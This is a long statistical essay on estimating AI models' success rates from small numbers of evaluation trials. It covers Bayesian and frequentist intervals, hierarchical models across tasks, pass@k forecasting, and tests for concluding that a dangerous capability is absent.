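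The uniform-prior credible interval and the Wilson score interval both contained the true rate almost exactly as often as they should. The Wilson interval is a non-Bayesian method that calculates the margin of error separately for each candidate rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true rate often enough but was wider than necessary. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the credible interval runs from 75% to 99.8% and the Wilson interval from 76% to 100%. An evaluator therefore doesn't need a prior to get a reliable interval, at least for a single success rate.

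The Bayesian method's good result was guaranteed, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability for every possible record, so if the true rates come from the prior, the interval must contain them 95% of the time on average. The simulation confirms that the calculation works, but it can't show whether the uniform prior suits real tasks.

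To address this, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but changed how they generated the true rates. They tried distributions centred on about 17%, 50% and 83%, as well as fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch between the prior and the true rates generally made the credible intervals too wide, so they contained the true rate more often than their stated level. This problem faded fairly quickly with more data, and the credible intervals generally still had at least as much coverage as the textbook ones.

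Those checks don't extend to very low success rates, where the uniform prior does worst. After ten failures, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.23% to 28.5%, and any record with a success gives an interval that starts higher, so the interval can never contain a true rate of 0.1%. At a true rate of 1%, coverage is about 90%. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals start at zero after ten failures, so they contain a true rate of 0.1% in 99% of evaluations. An evaluator who suspects that a dangerous capability is extremely rare should not rely on the standard two-sided credible interval from a uniform prior.

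### Rare events and calibrating priors

Some of the strongest evidence against plug-in forecasts comes from climate science and insurance, where people estimate the chance of extreme events from short records. They often use maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. For success counts, that value is *s*/*n*. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends earlier work by Jewson and colleagues to 18 statistical models and sample sizes from 5 to 200. Its simulations fit a model to artificial data, calculate the level that a new observation should exceed with a given probability, and count how often new observations exceed it.

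One example uses the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. If the average wait were known exactly, only 1% of waits would last more than 4.61 times the average. The plug-in method sets the 1% threshold at 4.61 times the average of ten observed waits. New waits exceed that threshold about 2.3% of the time (the exact frequency is (1 + 4.61/10)⁻¹⁰). This happens because new waits exceed the threshold much more than 1% of the time when the observed average is too low, which outweighs the opposite error when it is too high.

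The error can be far larger for models with more parameters. One of the study's cases used ten observations from a generalised extreme value distribution, which climate scientists use for yearly maximums such as the hottest day. Events with a stated probability of 1 in 500 occurred at a rate between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15, more than 25 times as often as predicted.

Jewson and colleagues call a prior "calibrating" if it is chosen to make predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For the exponential distribution, this prior is proportional to one over the event rate. Averaging over the posterior raises the 1% level from 4.61 to 5.85 times the observed average, and new values then exceed it exactly 1% of the time, whatever the true rate. Such exact priors exist when a change of units can turn any version of the model into any other. Switching from hours to minutes, for example, changes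 the rate of an exponential distribution but not its form, so a method that works at one rate works at all of them. The generalised extreme value distribution lacks this property, and its calibrating prior reduces the error but leaves large discrepancies with only 10 to 30 observations.

These results don't carry over directly to success counts. Changing units can't turn a 1% success rate into a 30% one, so a prior that works well at one rate can work badly at another. Ten trials also have only eleven possible counts, and the next attempt has only two possible outcomes, so there is usually no level that future results will exceed exactly 1% of the time.

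One could instead require the average forecast to equal the true rate *p*, whatever *p* is. The observed pass rate is the only estimate from *n* trials that does this, because the average of any estimate is a polynomial in *p* and two different estimates can't have the same polynomial. By this standard, the plug-in estimate for the next attempt is perfectly calibrated, even though plug-in methods do badly in the tests on extremes.

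But errors can cancel out in an average. When the true rate is 1%, most ten-trial evaluations report 0%, which is too low, and a few report 10% or more, which is far too high. Someone who reads a report of 0% wants to know how often models with that result later succeed. If all true rates are equally common, models that have failed all ten trials succeed on 8.3% of next attempts, as the uniform prior predicts. If the rates follow Beta(0.3, 1), they succeed on 2.7%, so no single prior is right in both cases. One lesson from the work on extremes does apply here, which is that treating an estimate as the truth is most dangerous when the data are few and the event being forecast is rare.

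### A medical test of the two methods

The comparison closest to an evaluator's decision comes from medicine. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) compares the two kinds of forecast in models that predict a patient's risk. The usual plug-in model estimates how much each factor, such as age or pulse, affects the risk, then treats those estimates as exact. The Bayesian version averages the predicted risk over all plausible values of those effects.

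They also explain why a doctor should use the average. Suppose that treatment benefits a patient who would otherwise have a bad outcome and harms one who wouldn't. The relative size of the benefit and the harm sets a threshold *z*, and the expected gain from treating a patient with risk *p* is proportional to *p* − *z*. When *p* is uncertain, the expected gain is proportional to the mean of *p* minus *z*, so the doctor should treat whenever the posterior mean is above *z*, regardless of the posterior's spread.

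For their first test, Sadatsafavi and Riley used records of 40,830 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I clinical trial, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They built models from random samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and tested them on the rest, 500 times for each sample size. They measured net benefit, which is the credit for treating patients who would have died minus a penalty for unnecessary treatment. The table shows how many patients a plug-in model would have needed to match the net benefit of the posterior mean computed with a flat prior on the effects.

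| Patients used to build the model | 2% risk threshold | 5% risk threshold | 10% risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 520 | 369 | 273 |
| 500 | 836 | 639 | 507 |
| 1,000 | 1,392 | 1,216 | 1,067 |

At the lowest threshold, averaging helped more than doubling the smallest sample would have. At the highest threshold, the gain was small, and with 500 patients it was indistinguishable from simulation noise. Averaging helped less when the prior was better. With a Jeffreys prior and a 2% threshold, the plug-in model would have needed only 327 patients to match averaging with 250.

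The results were more mixed in a second test on artificial data. The posterior mean again did better at low thresholds, but worse than the plug-in forecast at the highest threshold, the risk level that a quarter of patients exceeded. With the smallest samples and a flat prior, the loss there was equivalent to discarding about 16% of the data. In the heart attack data, the posterior mean from a flat prior also had a higher mean squared error than the plug-in forecast in small samples, even though it led to better treatment decisions. A forecast can therefore be less accurate on average but more useful near a particular threshold.

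The medical models estimate several effects at once, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about ten runs of a single task. The argument about thresholds still applies. The policy from the previous section requires extra safeguards when a model's next attempt has at least a 5% chance of success. With ten trials and a uniform prior, the predictive probability is never below 8.3%, so the developer must add the safeguards whatever the results. With the Jeffreys prior, the predictive probability is 4.5% after no successes and 13.6% after one, so the decisions are the same as with the observed pass rate.

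The uniform prior always leads to safeguards, which are unnecessary if the true rate is 1% and required by the policy if it is 10%. The other two methods lead to unnecessary safeguards in 9.6% of evaluations when the true rate is 1%, and leave out required ones in 35% of evaluations when it is 10%. Which method is better depends on how often models are really above the threshold and how serious each kind of mistake is. A developer who wants the evaluation to affect the decision needs either more trials or a prior that allows a result below 5%.

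### Ranking models

With equal numbers of trials, the uniform prior doesn't change how models rank. Hariri and colleagues ranked eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and measured how many trials per problem it took to settle on the ranking obtained after 80. Their Bayesian method needed an average of about 44 trials on one set and 27 on another, compared with about 70 and 49 for rankings based on pass@*k*. A plain average of the scores would therefore have done exactly as well as the Bayesian method. The 80-trial reference ranking also used average scores, which gave methods based on the average an advantage over pass@*k*.

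The Bayesian approach adds a probability that the ranking is right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing success rates for two models from their posteriors and counting how often one is higher. For Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" and the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10, uniform priors give a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher success rate. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier finding that a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time by chance, because the 37% assumes that the two versions have the same success rate. The 90% assumes that the two rates are unrelated before the trials, which makes a very large difference between them quite plausible. An evaluator who expected two versions of the same model to perform similarly would get a lower probability from the same twenty runs.

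## What if the trials are spread over tasks of different difficulty?

Many evaluations run a model a few times on each of many tasks and report one average. AISI's figure of 73% for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges is an example. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in how many tasks they can solve. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks ten times. A steady model has a 30% success rate on every task, while an all-or-nothing model always passes three of the tasks and never passes the other seven. Both succeed in about 30 of their 100 runs. But the steady model has a 97% chance of solving any given task at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so it will probably solve all or nearly all of them, while the all-or-nothing model will solve only three, however often it tries.

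An evaluator who pools the hundred runs and uses a uniform prior gets a predictive probability of 31/102, or 30.4%, for either model. That is a reasonable forecast for one run on a task picked at random, but the pooled rate also implies a pass@10 of about 97% for both models, which is far too high for the all-or-nothing model. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the evaluator has to calculate pass@*k* for each task and then average the results, because pass@*k* of an average rate generally differs from the average pass@*k*.

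### A new run or a new task

The forecast also depends on whether the next run is on a task the model has already attempted. With a uniform prior, the all-or-nothing model has a 91.7% chance of passing a task it has passed in all ten previous runs, and an 8.3% chance of passing one it has failed in all ten. On a new task, the best guess is about 30%. An evaluator who knew the model was all-or-nothing could predict every later run on that task from a single result, but a single result from the steady model would be almost no help in predicting later runs.

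Milletarì and Kundu accordingly separate a model's average success rate on a fixed set of tasks from its average on the wider population that the tasks came from. If an evaluator runs each of *M* tasks *N* times, the variance of the observed average, as an estimate for the population, is

τ²/*M* + *q*/(*MN*),

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run. Extra runs on the same tasks shrink only the second term. For a claim about those same tasks, only the second term matters.

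Pooling gives both models in the example a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 4.6 percentage points. For the all-or-nothing model, the correct standard error is zero for the same ten tasks, since every repeat gives the same result, and 14.5 points for the population of tasks, since its hundred runs count as only ten trials, one per task, when the question is about new tasks. Three tasks solved out of ten give a 95% credible interval of 11% to 61% for the share of new tasks it would pass, whereas the pooled count gives about 22% to 40%.

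Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping the runs by task gave 7.3. Their formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population. That is doubtful when someone chose the tasks deliberately, and more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice.

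### How uneven are real tasks?

Some benchmarks come close to the all-or-nothing pattern. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) reports AISI's tests of four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general AI assistants, with about ten runs per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time.

Other results are more mixed. *Bank-World* (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Depending on the model, 11 to 19 of the tasks had both successes and failures. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small model, Tmax-9B, passed about 55% of single attempts on a set of command-line tasks. If it had that success rate on every task, it would almost certainly solve each one within 32 attempts, but it solved only 84% of them. It trailed a larger model, GLM-5.2, by 17.7 points on single attempts and 8.0 points with 32.

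Retries can nearly eliminate the difference between two models' results. Milletarì and Kundu found that extra training on business tasks raised a language model's average pass rate by 4 to 15 points in all five areas they tested. With five attempts per task, the trained and original versions were no longer statistically distinguishable, and with twenty, their results were almost identical. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. That would matter to an attacker with one attempt, but hardly at all to one with twenty.

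A record of only failures doesn't prove that a task belongs in the "never" group. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then ran eight more times on each of the 83 tasks and solved 7 of them, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight runs.

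### Letting the tasks inform one another

An evaluator could treat all the tasks as identical and pool the counts, or treat them as unrelated and give each its own uniform prior. Pooling ignores differences in difficulty, and separate estimates are noisy when each task has only a few runs. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates a separate success rate for each task but also uses the results from the other tasks.

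A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, illustrates the problem using data on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. It uses each player's first 45 turns at bat to predict the rest of his season. The four players with the best early records got a hit 36.7% of the time at first and 28.8% afterwards, while the three with the worst went from 17.8% to 29.2%. Much of the early difference was luck, so a forecast that moved every player towards the average would have been more accurate than one that assumed each player's early rate would continue.

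A hierarchical model does this by adding a level above the tasks:

1. Each task *i* has its own success rate, *p*ᵢ, drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), that all the tasks share.
2. Given *p*ᵢ, the model succeeds in *s*ᵢ of *n*ᵢ runs on that task, with the usual binomial probabilities.
3. The evaluator doesn't know *a* and *b*, so they get a prior too.

If *a* and *b* were known, the predictive probability for another run on task *i* would be (*s*ᵢ + *a*)/(*n*ᵢ + *a* + *b*). This is the same formula as for a single task, but *a* and *b* now describe the other tasks instead of coming from a general rule such as Jeffreys's. This probability is a weighted average of the task's own pass rate, with weight *n*ᵢ/(*n*ᵢ + *a* + *b*), and the shared mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*). The larger *a* + *b* is, the more alike the tasks are and the more weight the shared mean gets.

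The counts themselves show which values of *a* and *b* are plausible. The probability of the whole set of results is a product of one beta-binomial term per task,

∏ᵢ C(*n*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) × B(*a* + *s*ᵢ, *b* + *n*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)/B(*a*, *b*),

and multiplying this by the prior on *a* and *b* gives their posterior, up to a constant. The evaluator then averages over both levels. For another run on a known task, this means averaging (*s*ᵢ + *a*)/(*n*ᵢ + *a* + *b*) over the posterior for *a* and *b*. For a run on a new task, it means averaging *a*/(*a* + *b*).

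The prior on *a* and *b* can matter as much as the prior on a single rate. The Stan tutorial requires *a* + *b* to be greater than 1, which is harmless for baseball players, who have similar success rates. But if the shared mean is *m*, the variance between tasks is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so the restriction keeps the variance below half of what it would be if every task had a pass rate of 0 or 1. An evaluator who copied that prior for GAIA would rule out the pattern AISI found there.

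### A task with no successes among easier ones

Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each and succeeds 7, 8, 8, 9 and 0 times. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only two candidates for the shared distribution of success rates, Beta(8, 4) and Beta(2, 1), and treat them as equally probable in advance. Both have a mean of 2/3, but the tasks' success rates are fairly similar under Beta(8, 4) and vary widely under Beta(2, 1).

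The results on the four easier tasks favour similarity, since they are about 2.5 times as probable under Beta(8, 4) as under Beta(2, 1). The ten straight failures on the remaining task are evidence against similarity, since they are about 19 times as probable under Beta(2, 1). Given all five results, the probability is 11.6% for Beta(8, 4) and 88.4% for Beta(2, 1). The table shows the chance that the next run succeeds under each approach.

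| Approach | Task with 0 / 10 | Task with 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0% | 90% |
| All 50 runs pooled, uniform prior | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Each task alone, uniform prior | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Shared distribution Beta(8, 4) | 36.4% | 77.3% |
| Shared distribution Beta(2, 1) | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Average over both candidates | 17.8% | 83.8% |

Including the easier tasks raises the estimate for the failed task from 8.3% to 17.8%. If the other tasks were hard, the estimate would fall, as it does with a Beta(0.3, 1) prior, which gives 2.7% after ten failures.

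The adjustment makes sense only if the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator had no reason to think success was likelier on one task than on another. If the failed task was the only one that required breaking modern encryption, results on the other tasks provide little evidence about it, and 17.8% is too high. The evaluator could then include difficulty in the model or leave that task out of the shared group.

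### A plug-in estimate one level up

Many researchers skip the third step, which gives *a* and *b* a prior. Instead, they find the values that make the observed counts most probable and treat them as known. This method, called empirical Bayes, averages over each task's unknown success rate but still uses a plug-in estimate for *a* and *b*, which determine the distribution those rates come from.

In the five-task example, choosing the better candidate and ignoring the other would give 15.4% instead of 17.8%. The error can be far larger when there are few tasks. Suppose a model passes 3 of 10 runs on each of two tasks. The best-fitting shared distribution is a spike at exactly 30%, which implies that every task has the same success rate. Under that distribution, the chance that the model would fail a new task a hundred times in a row is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion. But the two results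 are only 8.6 times as likely under the spike as under a uniform distribution of task rates. An evaluator who initially considered the two distributions equally likely would still give the uniform one a 10% probability, and would put the chance of a hundred straight failures at about one in a thousand.

If the model fails every run on every task, the fitted spike is at zero and the forecast is 0%, the same as the observed pass rate. With a hundred or more tasks and mixed results, the data usually determine *a* and *b* well enough that the shortcut does little harm, provided a beta distribution describes the tasks well.

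### AISI's hierarchical method

HiBayES, which Luettgau and colleagues developed at AISI, extends this structure to evaluations with several levels, such as tasks within subjects within broad domains. It works with the log-odds of success, so the evaluator can add effects without pushing a rate below 0% or above 100%. For GAIA, the log-odds are the sum of an effect for the language model, one for the task's difficulty level, one for the individual task, and a slope multiplied by the amount of reasoning effort allowed. Each group of effects comes from a shared distribution, so estimates for levels with few runs also use data from the other levels.

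These effects give a predicted rate, *m*. The actual rate is then drawn from Beta(*m*φ, (1 − *m*)φ), where φ corresponds to *a* + *b*. A low φ lets a task be nearly always or nearly never solved even when *m* is somewhere in between. Luettgau and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical version that lacked the draw from the beta distribution. The beta-binomial version did better on WAIC, which estimates from the fitted data how well a statistical model would predict new data. That is good evidence for allowing extra variation between tasks, although they didn't test the forecasts on tasks left out of the fit.

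HiBayES also changed some overall averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, while the HiBayES average is midway between the two domain scores. Neither average is right in general, because the simple one reflects the mix of questions in the data and the HiBayES one treats coding and reasoning as equally important.

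Luettgau and colleagues also say that simple standard errors are too narrow, but their comparison overstates the difference. They compare error bars of one standard error with 95% credible intervals, which would be about twice as wide even if the two methods agreed. For the coding questions, the credible interval runs from 44% to 49%, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 50%. The methods should differ most in their predictions for a third domain, where the prior matters a great deal. Under that prior, domains typically differ from their shared mean by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart.

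### Forecasting many attempts on many tasks

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested how well a hierarchical model could predict the share of a set of problems that a language model would solve within up to 1,000 attempts. The predictions used far fewer attempts per problem. They were checked against full records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or between 50 and 100 per problem.

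Their method fits *a* and *b* to the counts by maximum likelihood, then averages 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the fitted beta distribution. They compared it with two older methods. The most common method fits a power law to pass@*k* at small *k* and extends the curve. A rising power law has no ceiling, so its forecasts often went above 100%. This method also treats the estimates at different values of *k* as independent, although they all come from the same runs. The other method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed pass rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, and it consistently underestimated pass@*k* for large *k*. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

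In one simulation with 64 problems, an average of four attempts per problem and 1,000 future attempts, the typical error was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 for the binned one. The simulation drew success rates from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution, so the beta-binomial fit was bound to do well. The tests on real problems are more convincing. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) later used the same beta-binomial layer to adjust predictions for mathematics questions and found that this brought pass@*k* closer to the observed values for up to ten attempts.

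Kazdan and colleagues also changed which problems get the runs. Each run goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. Once the model has solved a problem, that problem gets no more runs until the model has solved all the others. This works because pass@*k* at large *k* depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Whether the model passes an easy one 25% or 75% of the time makes no difference over 1,000 attempts. The rule helped most in simulations with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, and hardly at all when most were hard. On the real data, they couldn't separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

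The beta assumption is also needed to extrapolate from the runs per task to a larger number of future attempts, a gap that Singh and Singh identified. If a model fails half the tasks in a population in all ten runs, a bound they derive puts the share it would fail in all of a hundred runs between 0.1% and 50%. The low figure applies if every task has the same success rate of about 7%, and the high one if the model can never solve the tasks it failed. The numbers of tasks solved in one run, two runs and so on narrow this range. Singh and Singh add that running the hard tasks more often can't by itself solve the problem. Kazdan and colleagues accept that their forecast may converge to the wrong value if the true rates don't follow a beta distribution.

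### Tasks that may be impossible

Jeffreys's approach sets aside some probability for a success rate of exactly zero, and a zero-inflated model extends this to many tasks. It assumes that a share π of the tasks is impossible for the AI being tested and that success rates on the rest follow a beta distribution. If half the tasks are impossible and the others have uniformly distributed success rates, ten failures in ten runs of one task raise the probability that it is impossible from 50% to 11/12, or 91.7%. The chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts at that task is then 7.5%.

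With a single task, the evaluator has to choose π by judgement, as Jeffreys did, but results from many tasks can help to set it. For example, if a beta distribution that fits the partly solved tasks predicts that ten tasks will have no successes, and forty have none, a positive π explains the excess. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues fitted hierarchical models by empirical Bayes to three sets of programming problems in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They found zero inflation (a positive π) particularly informative where many success rates were at or near zero.

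The fit can't show that any particular task is impossible, though, because a success rate of one in a million would produce the same ten failures. In the coding-agent experiment, labelling all 83 unsolved tasks impossible after eight runs would have been wrong for at least some of them if the later successes were not due to the modifications, as the paper suggests. The difference between a rate of zero and one in a million hardly matters when forecasting ten or twenty attempts, but it could substantially change the forecast for a million attempts by many users.

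### Choosing which task to run next

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use earlier results to choose each run, but their goal is to estimate how many tasks have a success rate above some threshold, such as 90%. They give each task its own beta posterior and use it to calculate the probability that the task's rate is above the threshold. The next run goes to the task where one more result should most reduce the variance of the number of tasks above the threshold.

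With a threshold of 50% and uniform priors, for example, one more run on a task with 5 successes in 10 would reduce the variance by about 0.013. For a task with no successes in 10, the reduction would be less than 0.0005, because its success rate is almost certainly below the threshold. Kazdan and colleagues' rule would still choose the task with no successes. That choice suits an evaluator forecasting thousands of attempts, who needs to learn about the hardest tasks. An evaluator counting dependable capabilities needs to learn about the borderline tasks instead.

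Kher and colleagues tested their rule on 15 simulated household tasks and 27 GAIA questions. On average, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than an equal allocation to estimate the count equally well. It gave no advantage on 100 harmful requests with a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all of them, and the rule kept allocating runs to the same requests to confirm that their refusal rates reached 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved more than half the runs.

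Their GAIA results also show that a single run per task can mislead. One run passed 17 of the 27 questions, but repeated runs suggested that only about six had a success rate above 90%. The average success rate was about 54%, so if the model had always passed or always failed each question, about 15 would have been above 90%. AISI found mostly all-or-nothing results with other models on the same benchmark, so the pattern depends on the model and its tools as well as on the tasks. An evaluator therefore can't safely apply a shared distribution fitted to one model's results to the next model.

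Choosing tasks this way doesn't distort the posterior, because the choice depends only on results that the posterior already includes. It would distort a simple average over all runs, since difficult or borderline tasks get a disproportionate share of the runs. The main limitation is that Kher and colleagues treat the tasks as unrelated, so results on twenty easy tasks don't affect their method's prediction for the twenty-first. They leave a hierarchical version to future work. Bowyer and colleagues note that an interval for pass@*k* over a whole dataset also needs a hierarchical model, and say they don't know how best to build a non-Bayesian equivalent.

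## What can be concluded when the model never succeeds?

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its longest attempts at "The Last Ones". After ten failures, the next attempt has an 8.3% chance of success under a uniform prior, and less under the other common priors. The model's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. If a developer considers a rate below 5% safe, ten trials are far too few to show that the model meets that threshold.

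### How high the rate could be

A model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten trials, the bound is 25.9%. A model with a higher success rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error is on the high side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has only 2.5% there, so its upper end is higher, at 31%.

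Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/*n*, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so 0.05^(1/*n*) is close to 1 − 3/*n* when *n* is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no deaths in a series of operations, but only for more than 30 patients. After ten trials the rule gives 30%, about four percentage points too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne) suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which gives 25.6% for ten trials and is within about 1% of the exact bound for any *n* of 3 or more.

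A Bayesian calculation gives a similar limit. With a uniform prior, the posterior after *n* failures is Beta(1, *n* + 1), and the probability that the success rate is above *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. The 95% upper limit is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), or 23.8% after ten failures, the same as the exact bound for eleven failures. This is a credible limit that depends on the prior, whereas the exact bound for ten failures, 25.9%, is a confidence limit that needs no prior.

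| Failures in a row | Chance that the next attempt succeeds (uniform prior) | Exact 95% upper bound | 95% limit (uniform prior) | Probability that the rate is below 5% (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 25.9% | 23.8% | 43% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 80% |
| 59 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | more than 99.9% |

Both upper limits mark the edge of the plausible range of success rates, so neither is a forecast. An evaluator who used 25.9% as the success rate would be treating nearly the worst case as the expected one. The predictive probability of 8.3% is the average of the rates that remain plausible after ten failures, weighted by the posterior, and half of the posterior lies below 6.1%. The error from using the upper limit grows over several attempts. A rate of 25.9% implies a 78% chance of at least one success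 in the next five attempts, whereas averaging over the posterior gives 31%.

Using a bound as an estimate can also make a danger look smaller, as in Winkler and colleagues' example of a newborn who tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The screening programme had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. Using the rule of three's bound, 3 in 13,000, as the false-positive rate gives the baby a less than 2% chance of having the disorder. Using Winkler and colleagues' posterior mean, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. An evaluator could make the same mistake when using an old model's record of no false positives to judge whether a new model's success was genuine or a scoring error.

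*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. Suppose an attack has two independent stages and a model has failed ten trials at each. The bound for each stage is 25.9%, the success rate at which ten failures in a row would have a 5% probability. Multiplying the two bounds gives 6.7%, but if both success rates were that high, the probability of all twenty failures would be only 0.25%. The highest chance of passing both stages that would still give twenty failures a 5% probability is 1.9%.

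*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists upper bounds on capabilities among the things that evaluations can't establish. A bound of 25.9% is compatible with this because it applies only to the success rate with the tools, prompts and budget that the evaluator used. Someone with better tools or ten times the budget could have a higher success rate, and no number of trials under the original conditions would rule that out.

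### Testing whether a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) write in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that evaluators often have evidence that a model can do something but rarely have rigorous evidence that it can't. They treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, assumes that the model's success rate is at or above it, and rejects that assumption only if a model exactly at the threshold would produce so few successes at most 5% of the time. With no successes in n trials, that probability is (1 − threshold)ⁿ, so the model passes the test when the exact upper bound is no higher than the threshold.

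This takes 29 straight failures for a threshold of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Ten failures are enough only for a threshold of 25.9% or higher. The test is much stricter than a policy based on the predictive probability. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls below 5% after 19 failures, when there is still a 36% probability that the true rate is above 5%.

An evaluator also has to consider the test's power, the chance that it clears a model whose success rate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%. Running 59 trials and allowing no successes clears that model only 55% of the time, because a single success fails it. Running 93 trials and allowing one success raises the power to 76%, and running 124 and allowing two raises it to 87%. All three plans have at most a 5% chance of clearing a model with a 5% success rate.

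The evaluator has to pick one of these plans in advance. Someone who runs 59 trials, sees one success and then extends the series to 93 under the more lenient rule gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a 5% success rate would pass this procedure 7.5% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates and lets the evaluator check the results repeatedly. To compare 1% with 5%, the evaluator starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and divides it by 5 after each success. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop there and conclude that the rate is below 5%. With no successes this takes 73 trials, and each success adds about 39. If the ratio falls to a chosen lower limit, the evaluator stops without that conclusion.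 With a lower limit of about 0.2, the power is close to that of the fixed plan with 124 trials, so clearing a model that can't do the task takes about two-fifths fewer trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

Testing several capabilities creates more opportunities for a false all-clear. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that it wrongly passes at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% chance of a false all-clear by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a threshold success rate of 5%, each capability then needs 104 trials without a success instead of 59. Simes's correction, also in the paper, is less strict. It sorts the tests from the strongest evidence of absence to the weakest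 and sets an easier standard for each one down the list, but by itself it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold.

An evaluator doesn't need a correction if they make a single claim, that all ten capabilities are absent, and make it only when all ten tests pass. If that claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its threshold, and that capability had at most a 5% chance of passing its own test.

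Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. That is unsurprising if the evaluators ran about ten trials. With so few trials, the test has no power at a 5% threshold, because even a model that fails every trial can't pass it.

### How much a clean red-team result proves

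A clean record can be consistent with a low rate and still be poor evidence for one, because a somewhat more dangerous model would often have produced the same record. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures this with a likelihood ratio. If a model gives harmful answers at rate *h*, and a safer one at half that rate, the probability of a clean record from the first divided by that from the second is

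[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *h*/2)]ⁿ.

If one model succeeds on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to have no successes in 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the result hardly helps to tell the two apart. Ten trials without a success favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of just 1.05, though they favour 15% over 30% by a factor of 7.

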